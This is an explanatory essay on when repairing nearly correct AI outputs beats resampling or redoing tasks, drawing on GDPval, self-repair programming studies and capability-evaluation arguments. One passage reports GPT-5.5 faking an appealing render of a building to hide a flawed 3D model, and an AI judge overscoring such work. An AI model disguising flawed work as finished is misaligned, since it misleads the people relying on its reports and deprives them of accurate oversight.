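# Repairing nearly correct AI outputs versus selecting correct ones

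## What is the difference between selecting a correct output and repairing a nearly correct one?

Large language models often make mistakes in the text and code they write. A user can still get a usable result by asking several times and keeping a correct answer, or by fixing an answer that is almost right. These methods require different skills and fail in different ways. Fixing can work even when the model never gets the whole task right.

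A small programming exercise shows the difference. A function must count the even and odd digits of a whole number, so that 123 gives one even digit and two odd ones, and -12 gives one of each. The exercise comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests, short automatic checks that run the code on known inputs. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, a study of what programmers value in generated code, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) describe a model's answer to this exercise that fails the tests until someone adds a call to `abs`, Python's absolute-value function.

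*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prints a wrong answer to the same task next to a corrected one, which makes the fault easy to see. The program turns the number into text, walks through the characters and converts each one back into a digit. With 123 this works. With -12 the first character is a minus sign, Python cannot read a minus sign as a digit, and the program crashes. The two versions differ in one line:

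```python
for digit in str(num):         # crashes on -12
for digit in str(abs(num)):    # works
```

The fix adds five characters and leaves the counters, the loop and the returned pair of numbers as the model wrote them. Other fixes would also work, such as the version in *From Output to Evaluation* (Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg, 2025) that removes the minus sign before counting. The repaired program has to be correct, but it doesn't have to match the answer key.

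An *output*, or *draw*, is one complete attempt by a model at a task. *Selection* means drawing one or more outputs and keeping a correct one unchanged. *Repair* means changing a wrong output until it is correct. *Redo* means discarding the output and doing the task from scratch. A *near miss* is a wrong output that a given person can repair with less effort than redoing the task. Asking the model for another attempt, even repeatedly, counts as selection. Joining the good half of one output to the good half of another is repair, because no draw contained the joined result.

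"Fixing" an AI output can mean repairing it or redoing the task. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work tasks, estimates the savings from a routine in which an expert gets an output from the model, reviews it, and tries again if it is not good enough. If the result is still unsatisfactory, the last step is to "fix it yourself", which here means doing the task alone. This is selection with redo as the fallback, and the estimate assumes that rejected drafts save the expert no work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and few professionals would probably throw away a sound spreadsheet because one column was wrong.

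### What each one asks of the person

Selection requires a person to recognise a correct output, and often a test can do this for them. For the digit counter, anyone can run the unit tests and keep whichever program passes, without knowing what a loop is.

Recognizing a correct output is harder when no test exists, and it includes being able to tell when none of the outputs is right. *GRACE* (2026) describes an automated selector that chose among four candidate answers to questions about tables of data. In 204 of its 263 decisions, at least one candidate was correct, and the selector picked a correct one 86.3% of the time. In the other 59, every candidate was wrong. The selector rejected them all in six of those cases (10.2%) and usually accepted a wrong answer. A person may do better than this program, but anyone who expects to find a correct output risks the same mistake.

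Repairing an output requires noticing that something is wrong, locating the error and correcting it, while selecting one requires only the first step. In the digit example, a failed test shows that something is wrong, and Python's error message names the line on which the program stopped, which mostly locates the error. The repairer still has to recognize that the minus sign is the cause and know how to remove it.

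Repair is rarely so easy. Another exercise in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* is to simplify 1/5 × 8/7 ÷ 12/20. The model's first answer was 4/21. Nothing crashes, and 4/21 looks as plausible as the right answer, 8/21. To notice the error, a reader has to redo the calculation or make a rough estimate (the product is about 0.38, and 4/21 is about 0.19). To locate it, they have to follow the working, which is correct as far as 16/42, where the model then divides the top by four but the bottom by only two. Correcting it then takes a second. The effort in a repair can therefore fall almost anywhere among noticing, locating and correcting the error, and the size of the final change is a poor guide to where.

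In both of these examples, a model made the repair. It was told only that there might be an error, so it also had to notice the error. A person can delegate any of the three steps to a model or a test suite and do the rest themselves.

### Why only repair can reach beyond the draws

Selection can return only what the model has already produced. Let *w*, the hit rate, be the chance that one output is acceptable as it stands. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* outputs is acceptable is

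1 − (1 − *w*)^*k*.

When unit tests decide what is acceptable, researchers call this quantity pass@*k*. A model that is right one time in twenty has a 64% chance of being right at least once in twenty draws, so repeated draws help. If *w* is zero, the formula gives zero for every *k*. Neither more draws nor a better judge can help in that case, because there is no correct output to select.

Most real cases lie between these, and selection is still limited by what the sample contains. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, put 150 competition-mathematics questions to three openly available reasoning models. They sampled 16 responses per question and took the most frequent answer as the model's vote. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and a correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in 87.7%. Even a perfect selector would therefore gain only about nine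 percentage points over the vote. When the vote was wrong, the sample contained the correct answer only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the remaining cases, a correct answer had to come from outside the sample.

Repair can produce a correct answer even when every candidate is wrong. The clearest demonstration so far is *Learning to Refine* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small model to read four candidate solutions to a mathematics problem and write a better one. When all four candidates were wrong, the trained model still reached the correct answer 5.9% of the time, with rates between 3.4% and 9.0% on individual benchmarks. Voting and ranking scored zero in these cases because they can only choose among the candidates. The effect of repair is small, and some of it may come from having another attempt at the problem rather than from anything in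 the wrong drafts.

Changing an answer can turn a right one into a wrong one. Ma and Zhang measured how often this happened when they let a model's vote be overruled by answers from programs the model had written. When five of eight programs had to agree on a different answer, they corrected 2.81 wrong votes per 100 cases and spoiled 0.67 right ones. When six had to agree, they corrected 2.59 and spoiled none. The programs were new attempts rather than repairs, but a person editing outputs runs the same risk whenever they misjudge which ones need fixing.

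In one sense, the claim that repair can reach any result is true but uninformative. A competent programmer can turn a shopping list into a working digit counter by deleting every word and typing the function, but the list contributes nothing to the result. A draft helps only if working from it takes less effort than working without it, so the definition of a near miss includes that comparison.

### Near for whom?

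How repairing an output compares with selecting a correct one depends on the person, because the same output can be nearly correct for one person and not for another. For example, a proof several pages long may have one false step. A specialist may see within ten minutes that a lemma needs an extra condition and fix the proof by adding it. A student who cannot tell which step is false is left with several pages of plausible text that they cannot use as a proof.

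More skill does not always make failing code more useful. A novice may be unable to fix the digit counter, and a very fluent programmer may write the whole function faster than they can read someone else's, so the failing code is not a near miss for either of them. It helps most when a person knows enough to find the fault but would still need a while to write the function. Some people could not do the task from scratch at all, so any repair they can complete is better than being unable to do it. These people matter most when the concern is misuse.

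To count the near misses in a set of outputs, one therefore has to specify who will read them and what else that reader has available.

### What this has to do with testing models for danger

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. This section concerns the evaluations that developers and governments use to judge whether a model could help cause serious harm. Because testing the harm itself would be dangerous, evaluators use safe substitutes, which *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls proxy tasks. Evaluators choose these tasks so that a model that cannot do them could not carry out the harmful plan either.

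Many tests of both dangerous and harmless capabilities use *all-or-nothing scoring*, which gives credit only to outputs that meet the whole requirement. With unit tests, for example, the digit counter without its `abs` call scores zero, just as an empty file would.

*Uplift* is how much better or faster a person does a task with the model than with the other tools they have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring it as the person's performance with the AI divided by their performance alone, so that 1.0 means no help and 5.0 means a fivefold improvement. The ratio doesn't include the model's performance alone, so a model can give uplift even if it is worse than its user at the task or fails at it every time. As *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) points out, uplift is a weaker condition than complementarity, which requires the human-AI team to beat both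 the person alone and the AI alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is too loosely defined to measure easily and that its meaning should come from an explicit account of the risk in question.

The *inability argument* is that a model is safe to release because it lacks the capability that a harm would require. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a team of testers lists the ways in which users or AI systems could cause the harm if nothing restricted the model. The testers then design matching proxy tasks and show that the model fails them even after extra training meant to bring out any ability it has. The developer also has to argue that the testers are about as resourceful as the people it is worried about. The case is stronger if the model also fails easier versions of the tasks, which gives a wide margin of safety. The argument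 is hard to make by itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which lists the objections to one such safety case, judges that many of them would be fatal if the case relied on inability alone. They weaken that case less because it relies mainly on safeguards and control measures.

The inability argument concerns harmful plans that a person might carry out with the model's help, but testers usually measure the model's own finished work. Using those measurements to support the argument requires an assumption about what a person could do with work that is unfinished or slightly wrong. A failing score on the digit counter clearly doesn't show that the model is no help to a skilled person. For longer and harder tasks, whether a failing score shows this depends on how often the failures are near misses, who could repair them, and how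 long the repairs would take.

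## When is repair cheaper than drawing again or starting from scratch?

Someone who can repair near misses can use more of a model's outputs than someone who can only select correct ones. Let *q* be the chance that one output is a near miss for a given person, and let *w* be the hit rate, as before. One output is then usable, either as it stands or after repair, with chance *w* + *q*. The chance that *k* independent draws contain at least one usable output is

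1 − (1 − *w* − *q*)^*k*.

With selection alone, the chance is 1 − (1 − *w*)^*k*.

Suppose a model gets a task right once in a hundred draws and produces a near miss once in five. After ten draws, a person who can only select has about a 10% chance of a usable result, while one who can also repair has about a 90% chance. Selection alone would need about 230 draws to reach 90%. If the model never got the task right but produced near misses at the same rate, selection would always fail, but repair would still have about an 89% chance of success after ten draws.

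These figures assume independent draws, but a model may make the same mistake on a task every time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all outputs are near misses on one task in five and none are on the others. The average *q* is still 0.2, but ten draws help no more than one, so repair succeeds on 20% of tasks instead of 89%.

The figures also assume that the person recognizes every correct output and every near miss. Someone who overlooks half of the near misses has a 65% chance of success in the last example, not 89%. Someone who instead overlooks an error keeps a wrong output and believes the task is finished.

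### What a try costs

Even a good chance of success may not justify the time someone spends reading the outputs. In the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues report an average human time *H* of 404 minutes and an average review time *R* of 109 minutes for the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. Professionals estimated *H* and other experts checked their estimates, while software measured *R* by tracking graders at work. The hit rate *w* is the share of blind comparisons in which a grader rated the model's work better than a professional's.

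The paper gives the model time *M* only relative to the professional's time. GPT-5 (released in summer 2025) was 90 times as fast as the professional, so *M* was about 4.5 minutes. GPT-4o (spring 2024) was 327 times as fast, so *M* was about 1.2 minutes.

Given these times, the 90% chance in the first example does not justify the reading. A person would read nearly five outputs on average before finding one they could use or repair. They would spend about 519 minutes reading for a task that takes 404.

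Now suppose that a professional draws once, reviews the output and does the task alone if the output is not good enough. Drawing and reviewing take *M* + *R* every time. The task itself takes another *H*, but only in the fraction 1 − *w* of cases where the output fails. The expected time is therefore

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

With GPT-5's hit rate of 39%, the task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o's hit rate of 12.5%, the task takes 464 minutes, which is an hour longer than without the model, or 0.87 times as fast.

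The professional could also keep drawing until an output is good enough. A second try happens only if the first fails, which has chance 1 − *w*. A third happens only if the first two fail, which has chance (1 − *w*)², and so on. These chances add up to 1/*w* tries on average, so the expected time is

(*M* + *R*)/*w*.

This takes 291 minutes with GPT-5, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone, and 882 minutes with GPT-4o, which is 0.46 times as fast. If *w* is zero, the professional never finishes.

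Both routines save time only when the hit rate *w* is above (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is 28% for GPT-5. Each further try saves time on average above that threshold and loses time below it, so retrying helps with GPT-5 and hurts with GPT-4o. Review time accounts for nearly all of the threshold, since a model that answered instantly would still need a hit rate of 27%.

OpenAI's public summary, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), says that models can complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that this figure leaves out human oversight and revision. When the professional has to read the output and redo the failures, a 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to 12%.

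### Giving failed outputs a value

Because "fix it" in GDPval means a redo, the formula for one try adds the full *H* after every failure, even a near miss. To include repair, replace that *H* with ρ*H*, where ρ, the repair ratio, is the time to repair a wrong output divided by the time to do the task from scratch:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)ρ*H*.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure ρ, so the value of 0.5 is an assumption. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their averages, and the other columns come directly from their paper.

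| Model | Hit rate | One try, then redo | Retry until right | One try, then repair (ρ = 0.5) | Time to retry until right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87x | 0.46x | 1.41x | 2.18*H* |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.59x | 0.95*H* |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08x | 1.28x | 1.67x | 0.78*H* |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12x | 1.39x | 1.71x | 0.72*H* |

If repairs take half as long as a redo, using GPT-4o saves the professional a good deal of time instead of wasting it. One try with GPT-4o breaks even when repairs take about 83% as long as a redo (ρ ≈ 0.83), so a failed draft has to save only about a sixth of the work.

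Whether 0.5 is realistic depends on the task and the person. METR, an organization that tests AI models, has estimated how long it takes to fix code written by AI agents, which gives a rough guide for programming. The ratio ρ also has to include checking the repaired version. On GDPval's averages, a full second review alone would bring ρ to 0.27, but someone who has just read a document can often check only their changes and whatever depends on them.

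### Repair it or draw again?

By the time an output has failed, the professional has already spent *M* + *R* on it and can't get that time back. From there, a redo takes *H*, a repair takes ρ*H*, and drawing until an output is correct takes (*M* + *R*)/*w* on average. Repair therefore beats drawing again when

ρ*H* < (*M* + *R*)/*w*.

With GPT-5 the right-hand side is 0.72*H*, so a professional should repair an output if that takes less than 72% of the time needed to do the task from scratch. With GPT-4o it is more than twice *H*, so drawing again takes longer than starting from scratch, and repair is the best option whenever it is faster than starting from scratch. The case for repair gets stronger as the hit rate falls, provided that the failures are no harder to fix.

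The rule also holds for someone deciding whether to draw just once more and repair the next output if it fails too. One more draw adds *M* + *R* and has probability *w* of avoiding a repair, so it is worthwhile only if *w*ρ*H* is greater than *M* + *R*, which is the same condition rearranged. If fixing a GPT-5 output takes less than 113 minutes, repair is quicker than drawing and reviewing another, even if the next one is certain to be right.

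If a person could not do the task at all, *H* and ρ are undefined, so the comparison is between the repair time itself and (*M* + *R*)/*w*.

### How bad were the failures?

Using a single value of ρ treats all failures alike, but GDPval's failures varied in severity. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the professional's version and asked other experts how bad they were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the output was usable but the professional's was stronger, for example because it had more helpful detail. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which meant harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a mistaken diagnosis. In another 23%, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred the model's output.

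Many of these failures might not need repair. A professional satisfied with acceptable work would reject only the 29% of losing outputs that were bad or worse. That raises GPT-5's hit rate from 39% to about 82%, and trying the model once and redoing the task where necessary is then 2.2 times as fast as working alone. The choice of standard affects this result more than the assumed ρ does.

A professional who wants work as good as their own has more to do. The acceptable but subpar outputs are the likeliest near misses, because adding missing detail to a sound document ought to take less time than writing it. The bad ones, which the paper illustrates with rambling nonsense and irrelevant answers, probably contain nothing worth repairing. Nobody timed repairs of either kind, but an invented example shows why the mixture matters. Suppose the bad and catastrophic failures need a redo and each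 of the others takes 30% of *H* to repair. The average ρ is then 0.5, as in the table, and one try gives the same 1.7x for GPT-5.

The professional can do better by repairing near misses and drawing again after hopeless outputs. Repairing a near miss takes 121 minutes, and a new draw has too small a chance of avoiding that work to justify its 113 minutes. Redoing a hopeless output takes 404 minutes, so even someone who can repair outputs has a reason to draw again, since the next one may be correct or at least repairable. This policy raises the figure from 1.7x to 2.0x.

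Catastrophic failures can also cancel out the time saved. They make up about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs, or nearly 2% of all its outputs. One try followed by a redo saves 44 minutes per task on average. If reviewers missed one catastrophic output in ten, that saving would disappear once the average damage per missed output reached about 400 hours of work. Patwardhan and colleagues say their estimate leaves out the harm from such mistakes, which can be very high in some fields.

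### What the averages leave out

The formulas use the average hit rate and the average task time, but in GDPval the two are related. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks grew longer, so failures are more common on the tasks that take longer to redo. Half of the 220 tasks take five hours or less, but the longest takes 100 hours.

Suppose that half the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins 60% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 18%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the expected redo time rises from 246 minutes to 310, and one try goes from a gain of 1.12x to a loss, at 0.95x. Repair at a ρ of 0.5 still gives a gain of 1.5x. These numbers are invented, and the real relation between task length and win rate may be weaker, but if GPT-5 wins longer tasks less often, using the averages understates the redo time and overstates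 the gain.

Patwardhan and colleagues give two reasons the formula can also overstate the cost of redrawing. A professional who sees what went wrong can improve the prompt, which should raise the success rate on the next try, and review gets faster as they come to know the task. But a failure also suggests that the task is hard for the model, so the next draw is less likely to succeed than the average suggests. The paper does not measure the net effect.

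The comparison also favors people working alone, because it treats the professional's own version as always good enough and includes no time for reviewing it.

### Is 109 minutes of review too much or too little?

Review time decides most of these results, so it matters whether people estimate it well. The programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, argues that they usually guess too low. His fraction compares the time someone spends getting a correct answer out of a model with the time they would need to do the work themselves:

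(*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*)/(*P* × *H*).

*W* is the time to write a prompt, *I* is the time the model takes, and *C* is the time to check the answer. *E* is the price of the model, converted into working time, and *P* is the chance that an answer is correct. If the result is above 1, using the model takes more time than it saves.

Apart from *W* and *E*, this is GDPval's cost of retrying until right, divided by *H*. On GDPval's averages, the fraction is 0.72 for GPT-5 and 2.18 for GPT-4o, matching the last column of the table. So, by the break-even rule, repair beats drawing again when ρ is smaller than the futzing fraction. Glyph doesn't draw this conclusion, because he treats time spent on a wrong answer as wasted.

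His worked example deliberately favors the model. A task takes a person 45 minutes, writing a prompt and checking the answer take five minutes each, and the model needs one minute. If the model is right on every second try, using it takes 0.49 times as long as doing the task without it. That fraction rises to 0.73 at one in three, 0.98 at one in four and 1.22 at one in five, where using the model takes longer than working without it. But even at one in five, the model would save time if the person prompted it once and could fix a wrong answer in half the time of a redo. The whole job would then take about 29 minutes on average instead of 45.

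Glyph gives several reasons why checking takes longer than people think. People remember the ten-minute prompt that saved four hours and forget the many that led nowhere. They also judge colleagues partly by how expert they sound, and a model sounds expert even when it is wrong. And when a junior employee believes a wrong answer, a senior one may have to deal with the consequences, so checking one output takes two people's time. The same biases lead people to overestimate *P*.

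This argument rests on known biases rather than a measurement, but GDPval's timings support part of it. Checking takes five minutes out of 45 in Glyph's example, or 11% of the task, while GDPval's graders took 27%. If checking took 27% in his example, the fraction would pass 1 at one correct answer in three instead of one in five. But the graders were comparing the output with a professional's version, and a person checking a single document might need more or less time.

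A survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia also suggests that the hidden work is large. Respondents said that AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, and that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026). More than a third of sessions failed outright and needed a restart or substantial rework. Glean, which sells workplace AI, sponsors the institute behind the survey. Because the six hours combine review, repair and redrawing, ρ can't be calculated from them.

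If GDPval's review time doubled, one try with GPT-5 followed by a redo would be slower than working alone, at 0.86x, and retrying until right would fall to 0.71x. Repair at a ρ of 0.5 would still be faster than working alone, at 1.17x. That figure may be somewhat too high, since an output that is slow to check is probably slow to repair too.

Giving the review to another model would help if its judgment were good enough, but there is reason to doubt that. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects, an AI judge scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose actual 3D model was flawed. The picture made the work look nearly finished, and a reviewer had to open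 the 3D file to see that it wasn't.

### Hit rates in 2026

The GDPval win rates above are from 2025, and today's models are much stronger, but no directly comparable figure for the newest ones has appeared. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The company now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on that test than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but that difference doesn't give either model's hit rate.

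The model time, *M*, has also changed, because current models work through a task in many steps. When the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on GDPval tasks, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. This probably matters little, because even if *M* were half an hour, the hit rate needed to save time would rise only from 28% to 34%.

Hit rates are still low on harder work. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched or beat the human professional on 16.1% of projects, up from 2.5% for the leading agent eight months earlier. If drawing and reviewing took the same share of the task as in GDPval, retrying until right at that rate would take about 1.7 times as long as doing the project by hand. One try followed by a redo would also be slower than working by hand, at 0.89x the speed, while one try followed by repair at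 a ρ of 0.5 would be faster, at 1.4x. The top score reported in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of demanding work in fields such as chip design, finance and law, is 12%.

The research organization Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Suppose that *w* is zero on such tasks and that drawing and reviewing again take 28% of *H*. Selection then never produces a result, and one try followed by a redo always loses time. Repair still saves time if ρ is below about 0.7.

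There is some reason to think that repair could take less work than starting from scratch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models earned 65% of the points on Epoch's scoring rubric on average, so much of what they produced was right. It doesn't follow that ρ is 0.35, because a rubric could give the same score to two outputs that need very different amounts of repair. A chart that lacks only a legible legend might need five minutes' work, while a research plan that is well organized around the wrong question would have to be redone.

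## At equal cost, does repairing an output beat sampling again?

GDPval has no repair times to use in the break-even rule. The controlled comparisons come from programming tasks where the model does the repair. A computer can test thousands of attempts, so an experimenter can give repair and resampling the same budget and compare how often each succeeds.

### One budget for drafts and repairs

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, scored selection by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes the tests. To score repair in the same currency, they used what they call a repair tree:

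1. The model writes several first programs for a task.
2. The computer runs each one on the tests. If one passes, the search is over. Otherwise the tests return an error message, such as an input for which the program printed the wrong answer.
3. A model writes feedback, a short explanation of why the program failed.
4. A model writes a repaired program, given the task, the failed program, the error message and the feedback.

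Every program in the tree counts against the budget. Ten initial programs with one repair each make 20 programs, so they should be compared with pass@20. Two initial programs with ten repairs each make 22, so they should be compared with pass@22.

Olausson and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller Code Llama on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a harder collection of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten drafts with one repair each succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh draws, while two drafts with ten repairs each succeeded 0.97 times as often as fresh draws. GPT-4's best setting beat fresh draws by 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS as a whole, but up to 34% on the competition problems. On HumanEval, the largest gains were 10% for Code Llama and 3% for GPT-3.5, which already solved nearly every problem. With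 small budgets, repair often had no advantage over fresh draws.

The two methods perform so similarly because they tend to work on the same tasks. When a repair and a new sample each count as one generated program, repair is the better choice only if it is more likely to pass. GPT-4's repairs passed 28.8% of the time on introductory APPS tasks and 8.6% on competition tasks, but new samples also pass more often on the easier tasks.

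Counting programs makes repair look slightly better than it is, because the explanations are left out of the count. Olausson and colleagues therefore recounted the budget in tokens, the word fragments that models produce and providers charge for, and found the same pattern. Repair looked somewhat worse when they made the attempts one at a time, as someone chatting with a model would, especially where the model was already likely to succeed.

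### Why several drafts help

With a fixed number of repairs per draft, generating more first drafts consistently improved repair's performance relative to sampling again. Generating more repairs of the same drafts rarely helped enough to justify the extra compute. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to the greater chance that a larger set of drafts includes one that is close to correct.

Suppose one draft in 20 passes, another one in five is close enough that each repair attempt works half the time, and the rest can't be fixed. A draft with one repair then produces a working program with probability 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15, so ten such drafts give an 80% chance of at least one success, compared with 64% for 20 fresh drafts. If we instead make two drafts and try ten repairs on each, the repairs will almost certainly fix any near miss, but there is only a 44% chance that either draft is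 correct or fixable, while 22 fresh drafts give a 68% chance of success. Measured differences are much smaller than in this invented example, probably because many real tasks are so easy or so hard for the model that the choice of method hardly matters.

### What a better explanation is worth

Olausson and colleagues suspected that models repair programs badly because they misdiagnose the errors, so they had a stronger model write the feedback while the weaker one wrote the programs. On HumanEval, Code Llama's repairs passed 9.1% of the time with its own feedback, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. In every pairing they tried, repair with the stronger model's feedback beat both sampling new programs and ordinary self-repair at every budget.

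This is good evidence about the bottleneck, but it isn't a fair test of cost, because the budget counts programs and leaves out the stronger model's explanations. Someone with access to GPT-4 could also ask it to write the program itself.

The last experiment replaced GPT-4's explanations with human ones. Olausson and colleagues took 20 APPS tasks, 14 of them introductory, and two failing GPT-4 programs for each. They recruited 15 graduate students and one professional machine-learning engineer, who each explained in their own words what was wrong with five programs. Two people explained each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each human explanation and 25 from each of two explanations it had written itself.

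| Task level | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Only two of the 80 human explanations contained code, so the participants mostly located the error and left GPT-4 to correct it. Olausson and colleagues also judged only seven of the human explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80.

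GPT-4 could nearly always write the fix once it had a good explanation, but it kept failing with a bad one. For about four explanations in five, either none of the 25 repairs passed or at least 23 did. For 16 programs, GPT-4's own explanations produced no working repair in 50 attempts. Human explanations produced at least one for seven of those programs, and for one of the seven, an introductory program, all 50 repairs worked.

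The participants saw the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, however, so the gain came from people working with GPT-4's diagnosis, not from people alone. Nobody recorded how long they took. The instructions suggested about an hour for five programs, or 12 minutes each, and GPT-4 could have generated many more programs in that time. The experiment shows that a person can make repair work much better, but not that the improvement is worth the person's time.

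### Have newer models changed the answer?

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave newer models up to five attempts at each HumanEval problem. In one arm, the model received its failed program and the error message before trying again. In the other, it generated five independent programs. Arimbur reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens, and that it matched or beat resampling for three of the four models.

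The token saving probably comes from the experiment's design. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling appears to have drawn all five programs every time, even when the first was correct. The last column below roughly corrects for this by assuming that resampling also stops at the first success and needs as many attempts as repair did.

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling | Tokens, resampling with early stopping (estimate) |
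|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195K | 219K | 91K |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112K | 231K | 66K |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155K | 255K | 83K |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102K | 223K | 61K |

On that estimate, resampling is cheaper for all four models, because a repair prompt has to include the old program and its error. The success rates support repair better, but they are confounded too. Arimbur ran repair at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and resampling at 0.8, where its choices vary. Repair's 2.4-point lead with the 70B model amounts to four problems, and some of it could come from the difference in temperature.

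Repair may have a clearer advantage when the model makes the same mistake in every sample. In Arimbur's small trial on 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at the first attempt and eight after repairs. Arimbur attributes the initial failures partly to the problems' rules for reading input and printing output, which an error message can reveal. The model might have broken the same rules in new samples, but Arimbur did not test this.

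In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment on much smaller models, using the same temperature for all retries. As in a placebo-controlled trial, it compared retries in which the model saw nothing new, saw its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, or also saw the real test output. With up to eight retries on 378 Python tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% by blind resampling and 68.8% with its failed program in view. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 77.8% by blind resampling and 73.5% with test output, and at 7 billion parameters the methods tied. Adding the test output gave no measurable improvement over the notice alone.

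Verma attributes the harm from repair to anchoring. A small model that could see its failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. The harm was smaller for models with better first attempts, falling from 13.8 points for a model that initially solved a fifth of the tasks to 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Arimbur's results fit that trend, since only the weakest of the four models did better by resampling. The largest model in Verma's experiments is far weaker than the models professionals now use, so the penalty may be gone for current models.

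Feedback can appear to help only because it is compared with a single attempt. Test output raised the success rate of Verma's 1.5-billion-parameter model 12.2 points above that of a single attempt, but left it 6.1 points below that of the same number of blind retries.

Feedback can clearly beat resampling in other settings, but not always because it identifies the fault. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), small models retried 354 failed robot-control programs. Feedback compiled from the failure raised the recovery rate by 18.1 percentage points over resampling. Feedback from a different run of the same task did almost as well, and the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance. The models seem to have gained mainly from general advice about the task.

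The strongest result for repair with equal resources comes from mathematics. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a prover that uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof and returns an error message when it rejects one. The baseline version proposed several candidates for each step and discarded the rejected ones. The other version sent each rejected step, with its error message, to a second model for repair. On 1,990 theorems, the version allowed one repair per step solved more at nearly every time limit. With eight candidates per step, its gain grew from 0.6 points at 100 seconds to 2.8 points at 600. At about 50 seconds it solved fewer theorems than the baseline, because repair delayed proofs that sampling alone would have finished.

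Most of the gain came from easy fixes. One repair attempt turned only 6.2% of 89,634 rejected steps into valid ones. The rate was 14.6% for steps that had made no progress and 1.8% for type mismatches, which usually call for a different approach to the proof. Second and third attempts added little. Some of the advantage may come from using a better model. The repair model was larger than the one that proposed the steps, and Deng and colleagues did not test having it propose new steps instead.

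### Is it repair if the model rewrites everything?

In these experiments, a second attempt counts as a repair whenever the model has seen the first. The model can do anything from changing one character to writing a new program, which is closer to sampling again.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures the difference by planting one to four single-line bugs in working programs, so that the lines that need to change are known, and instructing the model to change as little as possible. Besides running the usual tests, it scores precision, roughly the share of the model's edits that the fix required. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of programs with a precision of 39.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost as many, 75.7%, with a precision of 71.8%. Extra attempts and test feedback raised the pass rates but did not make the edits more precise. Without the instruction to edit minimally,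 GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20%.

Newer models still differ in this way. On a harder set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3% with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%.

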